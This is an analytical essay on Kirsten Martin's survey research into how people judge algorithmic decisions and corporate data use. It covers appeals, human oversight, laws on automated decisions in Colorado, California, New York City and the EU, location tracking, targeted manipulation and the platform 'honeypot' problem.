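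The claim makes sense if the comparison is with decisions whose outcome respondents did not know. Survey 2 included such decisions, and its results imply an average rating of about 51 for unimportant ones and 4 for important ones. Compared with those averages, a good outcome raised ratings by about 19 points for important decisions and did not raise them for unimportant ones. A bad outcome lowered ratings by about 8 points for important decisions and 61 for unimportant ones. People may assume that a playlist will suit them but not that an insurer will pay. Martin and Waldman do not make this comparison, and it depends on two separate groups of respondents.

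There may also be an error in the insurance data. The paper lists each decision's outcomes under a heading that puts the bad one first, but it lists the paid insurance claim before the unpaid one, and the advertising outcomes are also reversed. It is unclear from the main text whether this is only a misprint. If the insurance data were reversed too, the hiring and insurance ratings would partly cancel out, and the gap for important decisions would look smaller than it was.

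The figures for unimportant decisions make a misprint more likely, at least for advertisements. If the advertising data were reversed, good and bad playlists would have had to differ by at least 119 points to produce the gap of 60.

### Public decisions and the value of human oversight

Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* applied the method to government decisions about which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where police should patrol, which health services a patient should receive and whom to release on parole. One group of 294 respondents rated decisions by a computer program, and another group of 305 rated the same decisions by "a group of individuals". Each person rated 30 vignettes.

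These vignettes also gave an error rate, from 10 to 50 percent, and the source of the data. Some of the data came from people's online browsing, and the rest was gathered for the decision. For programs, the vignettes described either no oversight, a notice to citizens, or a professional who oversaw the decision.

| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program with human oversight | 8.94 |
| Program with notice | −3.86 |
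| People, no program | −8.72 |
| Program with no notice or oversight | −26.39 |

Human oversight did well here, although it had rated below notice in Survey 5 of the study of firms. Compared with notice, it added 19 points for parole and 17 for policing, where Waldman and Martin had expected it to help least, but only 2 for potholes, which could be chance. Once a human oversaw the program, the importance of the decision no longer made a statistically significant difference to its rating. This gives some support to the threshold model as a description of what people accept, since human oversight reduces the program's role.

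Several differences could explain the better result for oversight. The decisions came from government rather than companies, and every vignette stated that some decisions were wrong, so there were clearly errors for an overseer to catch. There were also fewer alternatives, and they did not include an appeal that could make oversight look weak by comparison. The vignettes without oversight stated that the organization neither told citizens nor checked the decision. That sounds negligent, so it probably made the other two options look better.

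Errors lowered ratings for people more than for programs. Each additional 10 percentage points of mistakes cost a human decision 14.84 points and a program's decision 10.80. Data from online browsing also cost human decisions more, 22.76 points against 8.33. Waldman and Martin suggest that respondents may trust machines to work properly, or may doubt that people can make sense of so much data. (Their introduction says that the source of the data brought no penalty, but their results show one for both groups.)

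### Newer experiments on hiring and race

A later experiment supports the finding on appeals but suggests a larger role for human involvement. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems whose features varied at random. Offering an appeal raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, while an independent bias audit raised it by 6.8 points. Letting a human make the final decision raised it by about 27 points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10 percent.

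This may help explain the weak results for human oversight in the study of firms. The job seekers' options said that a human would make the decision, whereas Martin and Waldman's vignettes said only that the company had hired someone to oversee it. People may see little value in a supervisor who might never look at their case.

Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. They may also see an appeal as a sign of respect. But respondents did not know how well the appeals worked, and some may have doubted that an appeal would help in a system that made many mistakes.

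The finding on race needs more qualification because Martin and Waldman told participants that a program had used race but not whom this favored. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 US participants. Some read about an algorithm that favored historically marginalized groups, and others about one that favored privileged groups or treated everyone alike. Participants across the political spectrum approved of equal treatment and condemned favoring the privileged.

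Participants disagreed about algorithms that favored the marginalized. For hiring, liberals rated such an algorithm as highly as one that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated it as poorly as one that favored the privileged. For bail, white participants disapproved of it, while participants from racial minorities approved. The large penalty in Martin and Waldman's study may therefore depend on respondents assuming that race was used to disadvantage minorities, or on who the respondents were.

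### From what people accept to what the law should require

Martin and Waldman recruited people who do online tasks, not a representative sample of Americans. They argue that such a sample is enough to test whether one factor affects another, and they removed respondents who appeared to click through without reading. That defense is reasonable for large effects, such as the penalty for race, but weaker for differences of 3 or 5 points, which a different mix of people could easily reverse. In the companion study, only about 3 percent of respondents were 65 or older, although one of the decisions was about services under Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for that age group.

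The cases were also hypothetical, and respondents judged decisions about other people. Someone who just lost a job may care more about an appeal than someone reading about a grocery store. A low rating also doesn't necessarily change behavior. Martin and Waldman warn that firms seen as illegitimate cannot survive in the market. But Wang and colleagues found that job seekers were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring than to call the practice legitimate. About 8 percent doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply.

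It is hardest to draw conclusions about law from findings about perceived legitimacy. Martin and Waldman say that their results do not justify the use of algorithms, and that adopting a popular safeguard would not make an algorithm legitimate in a democracy. Yet they also advise policymakers to consider limits on what data algorithms may use, and for what purposes, instead of procedural safeguards. Judging by the results, the public would probably welcome such limits. But the surveys measured approval, not whether a procedure prevents harm, so they don't show that the procedures are useless. An audit might uncover discrimination even if it doesn't impress people, and they might be reassured by an overseer who approves everything.

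Limits on the data a program may use also depend on procedures. Without audits, a ban on using race would be hard to enforce. The vignettes told respondents that a program had used race, but in practice someone has to discover this, often by testing for data that stands in for race, such as a postal code.

### Current law on automated decisions

Martin and Waldman criticized the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for relying on procedure, but their evidence partly supports it. Article 22, its main rule on automated decisions, gives people a qualified right to human intervention and to contest the result. This is close to an appeal, the procedure that did best in their study.

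They also wrote that the United States required neither notice nor impact assessments for algorithmic decisions. Some state and city rules now go further, although two of the most important do not start until January 1, 2027:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | In force | Human intervention and a right to contest some fully automated decisions |
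| EU AI Act, rules for hiring systems | Start date uncertain after reports of a delay | Human oversight |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Bias audit and notice to job applicants |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| California privacy regulations | Start January 1, 2027 | Notice, and either an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

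New York City relies on two procedures that did little to improve ratings in the study of firms. Employers must also explain how to request an alternative process, but the rules do not require them to provide one.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* comes closer to what respondents wanted. It requires companies to explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days and, on request, to offer "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the evidence and may not simply default to the program's output. These conditions address human checks that exist in name only, but companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers hiring and insurance claims but excludes advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, a distinction between important and unimportant decisions similar to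 the one Martin and Waldman's respondents made.

The law does less to regulate the grounds for a decision, which mattered most in the surveys. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the earlier act required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one focuses on notice and disclosure. Existing discrimination law still applies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and the companies that use their tools. The act gives individuals no new right to sue.

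Colorado's protections may also take time to have any effect. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. The implementing rules were still in draft in October, when Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked for at least another year to comply, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The state had promised only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

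California gives people a stronger right to appeal, but fewer people have it. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the state's regulations apply only when a program substantially replaces human judgment, and only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds. Those businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But an employer is exempt from that duty if it uses a program solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the program works without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant could therefore have no right to appeal under these rules, even though Martin and Waldman found that appeals did the most to make bad outcomes acceptable.

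## What firms owe people whose data they hold

Martin has long argued against the common view that people who click "agree", or simply use a website, give up any claim over the information they hand to the company. On that view, the company may store the information, sell it or find a new use for it, as long as it did not lie about its plans. Her two studies that test this view most directly came out in 2020, from work she did at George Washington University.

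Two familiar definitions of privacy lead to the view that people have no privacy left in information they have disclosed. If privacy means that other people cannot see or reach someone, anyone who goes online loses some of it. If it means control over information about oneself, a person loses it once somebody else has a copy.

Martin thinks people disclose information under norms, or shared expectations about how others may use it in a given setting. A patient who gives health information to an insurer expects the insurer to use it to decide which prescriptions to cover. If a bank later uses it to judge the patient's finances, the bank violates the patient's privacy, even though the patient gave the information willingly.

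This idea draws heavily on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. Consent is only one possible condition, so it cannot make a flow appropriate if the recipient does not belong in the setting. If a new practice breaks an established norm, the next step under the theory is to judge whether the norm or the practice has the better moral justification.

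In 2016, Martin described such norms as a social contract, an agreement within a community about who may use which information and for what. This account agrees with contextual integrity on most cases. Contextual integrity describes a flow of information more exactly, while the contract helps explain why the firm in particular has obligations, since it is a party to the agreement. But few users have ever negotiated with a website or literally agreed to such a contract, so it has to be a claim about what they can reasonably expect.

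### The privacy paradox

People tell researchers that they value privacy, yet they keep giving their data to companies. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and advertisers have used it to defend their practices. Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, points out that the two facts conflict only if sharing data means giving up privacy. She distinguishes two versions of that assumption and opposes both:

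| View | What sharing data means | What the firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong paradox | People have no privacy expectations left | Nothing |
| Weak paradox | People trade privacy for benefits | Not to deceive them or obstruct their choices |
| Martin's view | People still expect the firm to follow privacy norms | To find out what they expect and respect it |

To test these views, Martin ran four factorial vignette surveys, a method she later used with Waldman. Across the surveys, 1,573 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated how far they trusted 40 hypothetical websites. Every website "silently" collected data and used it to tailor services, offer discounts, improve the site or target advertising. Survey 1 described only this collection and first use. Survey 2 added a second use of the data, Survey 3 added access by an outsider, such as a hacker, and Survey 4 added both.

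| Detail added to the vignette | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site sells the data to a tracking company | −48.77 | – | −30.85 |
| Site sends advertising to the user's friends | −46.75 | – | −27.22 |
| Site may run experiments on its users | −18.63 | – | −11.32 |
| Site removes names and improves its service | +9.24 | – | +7.00 |
| Outsider downloads user records | – | −47.88 | −36.83 |

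These figures are evidence against the strong paradox. If people gave up all expectations when they shared data, a later sale would not affect their trust. Respondents also distinguished between uses, and trusted a site more when it removed their names and used the data to improve its service.

The evidence for the weak paradox was not much stronger. In Survey 2, the other first uses of the data raised trust by only 6 to 8 points compared with targeted advertising, far less than selling the data lowered it.

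Martin also found that selling data damaged trust about as much as a hack did when she compared two separate groups of respondents. When the same people read about both in Survey 4, the hack damaged trust more, by about 6 points.

She then ran an experiment with real money. Each participant received 30 cents and could keep it or pass it to a partner, described as a website whose designer had programmed its decisions. If they passed it, the money tripled, and the partner could keep all 90 cents or share it equally. A participant who cared only about money should have passed if they thought the partner was more than two-thirds likely to share. Before playing, most participants read how the designer treated users of his website in his other work.

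| What participants read about the partner | Passed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about privacy (separate survey) | 72% | 73% | 82% | 76% |
| Shows ads without tracking users | 73% | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Sells access to users' behavior through an ad network | 64% | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| Recently lost user data to a hacker | 64% | 70% | 77% | 78% |

The nine-point gap between the two kinds of advertising in the first round is at the edge of statistical significance and came mainly from people with less trust in websites. Among those with moderate trust, 75 percent passed money to the partner who did not track users and 60 percent to the one who used an ad network. Participants with high trust did not make this distinction.

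In round 1, the partner people read nothing about did almost as well as the one who protected privacy. If people assume a company behaves well when it says nothing, companies gain little in the market by protecting privacy and have a reason not to mention tracking.

Martin concludes from these results that firms have a positive duty to identify and respect what customers reasonably expect. Firms already have to protect customers' data from hackers, and customers react to some privacy violations much as they react to hacking. In her view, an accurate privacy notice is not enough. In 2020 she complained that US regulators would accept a notice saying "we sell your data to the highest bidder" as long as it was true. The website has this duty even if an outside tracker misuses the data, and respondents trusted the website less in such cases.

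The surveys support the claim that customers have expectations a firm could discover if it tried. But lower trust does not by itself establish a moral duty, just as perceived legitimacy does not justify an algorithm. To argue for that duty, Martin relies on philosophers and legal scholars who argue that people need privacy to develop as individuals, form close relationships and take part in society.

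### Location data

Under a traditional doctrine in American law, people have no protected privacy in their public movements. Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, tested whether the public agrees. They recruited about 1,500 people from a panel representing the US population and divided them among three surveys. Each person read 30 vignettes and answered "Is this OK?" on a slider from −100 to +100.

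In a typical vignette, an employer gets location data from a mapping app and uses it to work out whether a person was at a liquor store. The second survey added how long the tracking lasted. The third also added an inference, such as whether the person has a drinking problem.

| What the vignette mentioned | Average rating, FBI | Average rating, commercial service such as Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Place | −0.04 | −47.14 |
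| Place and length of tracking | −11.20 | −46.09 |
| Place, length of tracking and inference | −35.67 | −46.80 |

Who received the data affected ratings most. Respondents rated data brokers about as badly as commercial services in all three surveys. The method of collection, such as a phone signal or a license-plate reader, changed ratings by about 10 points at most.

The type of place also mattered less than the legal doctrine suggests. In the first survey, respondents found it slightly more acceptable for someone to learn that a person was at home than at a restaurant. They objected more to tracking people to a voting site, which is a public place.

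Longer tracking lowered ratings in the second survey but had almost no effect in the third. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who worry about long surveillance are really worried about what it can reveal. Another explanation is that ratings in the third survey were already so low that they had less room to fall. For data brokers, the length of tracking made little difference even when the vignette mentioned no inference.

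The averages may also understate opposition to tracking. The researchers removed people who put the slider at one end for more than 25 of the 30 vignettes, along with people who rarely moved it. The share removed rose from 10 percent in the first survey to 16 percent in the third, which had the most intrusive vignettes. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have sincerely rejected all tracking.

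A follow-up with about 300 Mechanical Turk workers compared "location data" alone with data used to find out whether someone was at a particular place. Naming the place lowered the average rating for the FBI from about +30 to +10. A firm that deletes GPS coordinates may therefore still not satisfy its users if it works out from other signals that they visited a clinic. Martin and Nissenbaum say their findings do not by themselves support any specific regulation.

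### Manipulation and consent

Martin's later work explains how data can also be used against the person it describes. In *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (Martin, 2022), she defines targeted manipulation as covertly using a specific person's vulnerabilities to steer their decision toward the manipulator's interests. It might happen as follows:

1. A data broker collects a man's searches, purchases and movements from many apps and websites.
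2. The broker's software infers something he never disclosed, such as a gambling problem or a shortage of money.
3. An ad network shows him a payday loan when he is most likely to accept it.
4. He does not know why he is seeing the offer, and people who might warn him never see it.

Persuasion, unlike manipulation, is open, so its target can argue back. Martin imagines an advertiser telling someone that it chose them because they seem to be diabetic and particularly tired. Most people would be outraged and walk away.

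Consent does not solve the problem, for two reasons. First, the man could not have known what he was agreeing to share. In an example Martin borrows from the legal scholar Dennis Hirsch, a company predicts who will default on a credit card from purchases of pads that stop furniture from scratching floors, which few shoppers would expect. Second, a purchase normally counts as consent because it reflects the buyer's preferences. If the seller has covertly interfered with the decision, the purchase is no longer good evidence of what the buyer wanted, so Martin groups manipulation with fraud and coercion.

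Lawyers and financial advisers also know their clients' weaknesses, but they have a professional duty to act in the client's interests. Data brokers have similar knowledge without any relationship to the person. Since manipulation is hard to detect, Martin would regulate every firm that knows people's weaknesses and can influence their decisions, without first requiring proof of harm. Outside auditors would examine data brokers and ad networks, and websites would answer for the third parties they allow to track or target their users.

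Under this proposal, regulators would not have to identify each manipulative advertisement, which is nearly impossible. But many firms have detailed data and a way to reach customers, so regulators would need a narrower test to decide whom to audit. Evidence that such targeting works is also mixed. Martin cites an experiment in which researchers blended people's faces into advertisements without changing their behavior. Her argument does not require every attempt to succeed, but the less often manipulation works, the harder it is to justify the cost of audits.

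### The honeypot problem

Competition might protect users if they could easily leave a company that misused their data. In *Platforms, Privacy, and the Honeypot Problem*, Martin (2023) explains why this protection can fail. A platform, in her sense, creates an exchange for other people, as eBay does for buyers and sellers. It does not set the prices of the goods, so it competes mainly through its rules, including those about data.

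Martin uses Gmail as one example. When email providers compete, they have reason to offer data rules that people like, because users can leave. Once leaving becomes difficult, perhaps because a user would have to give everyone a new address, a dominant provider can adopt rules that benefit the company and harm users. The service remains free, so a court that looks only for higher prices will miss the harm.

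Martin compares this with Sabre, a flight-booking system that American Airlines owned in the 1970s. Sabre listed American's flights first, which helped the airline but made it harder for travel agents to find the best flight.

A platform becomes a honeypot when its owner uses an attractive service to collect data and then exploits the data in another business. Martin argues that two mistaken ideas of privacy excuse this. If privacy means concealment, Gmail's users gave it up when they wrote their messages. If it means protection from intruders, Google respects users' privacy as long as it keeps other companies out, whatever Google itself does with the messages.

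The legal scholar Erika Douglas imagined the government forcing Google to give other companies access to users' email. She argued that privacy would not count as a form of competition in that case, because Google and those companies compete to sell advertising, not to offer private email. Martin objects that people share their messages in order to use email, so the quality of email is what matters. She also disagrees with Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld, who argue that a free service can be understood only together with the business that profits from it. She says that, by their reasoning, a carmaker that sold cheap cars and made its profits from compulsory repairs would be only a repair business.

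Martin proposes that courts treat data rules as part of a service's quality and recognize that a dominant platform can abuse its power through them. Under her approach, Google could use email data to run and improve email but not to target advertising, even if the data stayed within the company. Some sharing with outsiders would be acceptable. When the speaker company Sonos asked Amazon for anonymized error rates to improve its response to voice commands, Amazon refused on privacy grounds, although Martin thinks users would have benefited. She does not propose a specific penalty or a way to measure the harm.

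The remedy also depends on how courts define a platform's purpose. Martin says that a company declares its purpose through the service it offers, which might tempt it to claim a very broad one. She limits this by asking why people use the service instead of where the company earns its profits. This test works well for email but less well for an app that combines messages, shopping and news.

### Revealed preference, free services and shifting norms

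Martin argues that people often cannot see what companies do with their data, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would accept. She is replying to the many economists who trust behavior more than surveys, because people can tell a researcher that privacy matters without giving anything up. She also compares the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but still share their data, to an imaginary "discrimination paradox". People who disapprove of discrimination still work for firms that discriminate, but nobody concludes that they approve of it.

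This comparison is a good answer to the claim that people who use a service waive any objection to its practices. It does not show how much people would give up for privacy, and the money experiment helps only a little with that question. Some participants who knew about the tracking acted on it, but 64 percent still passed money to the partner with the ad network, and by round 4 the gap between the two kinds of advertising had shrunk to three points. Participants' own data was also never at risk. The experiment measured whether tracking other people made a partner seem less trustworthy with money. A closer test would offer people the same service in two versions, one free with tracking and the other paid without it.

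The prices of advertised products also matter to the argument that targeted advertising pays for free services. Martin is not against advertising, and in her experiment the partner who showed ads without tracking lost no trust. She cites research by Eduardo Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti, who found that products in targeted ads cost more and came from lower-quality sellers than untargeted alternatives. Users may therefore pay part of the cost of a "free" service when they shop.

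But her studies do not measure whether untargeted advertising would bring in enough money to keep the same services free. The survey vignettes offered discounts and a faster website, but respondents never had to choose between being tracked and either paying a fee or losing the site. They may dislike being tracked in exchange for free services and still prefer it to paying for a subscription, especially if they have little money.

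The objection from shifting norms is harder to answer with surveys. If privacy depends on what people expect, and people come to expect whatever companies do, then a company could make surveillance acceptable by continuing it long enough. The location study gives some evidence against this, because respondents rated commercial tracking far below zero even though it was already widespread. However, each survey records opinion at one time, so it cannot show whether resistance is fading. In the 2020 paradox paper, Martin left changes in trust over time to future research.

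Surveys also cannot show whether an accepted norm is a good one. Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately set that question aside in the location study. Contextual integrity can address it through a further step, moral justification, and Martin can appeal to the value of privacy for individuals and society. Either argument could justify condemning surveillance that everyone had come to accept. But moral argument could then override expectations of privacy that are too high as well as those that are too low. A firm that wants to know what it owes its users would have to find out what they expect and then judge whether those expectations are justified.
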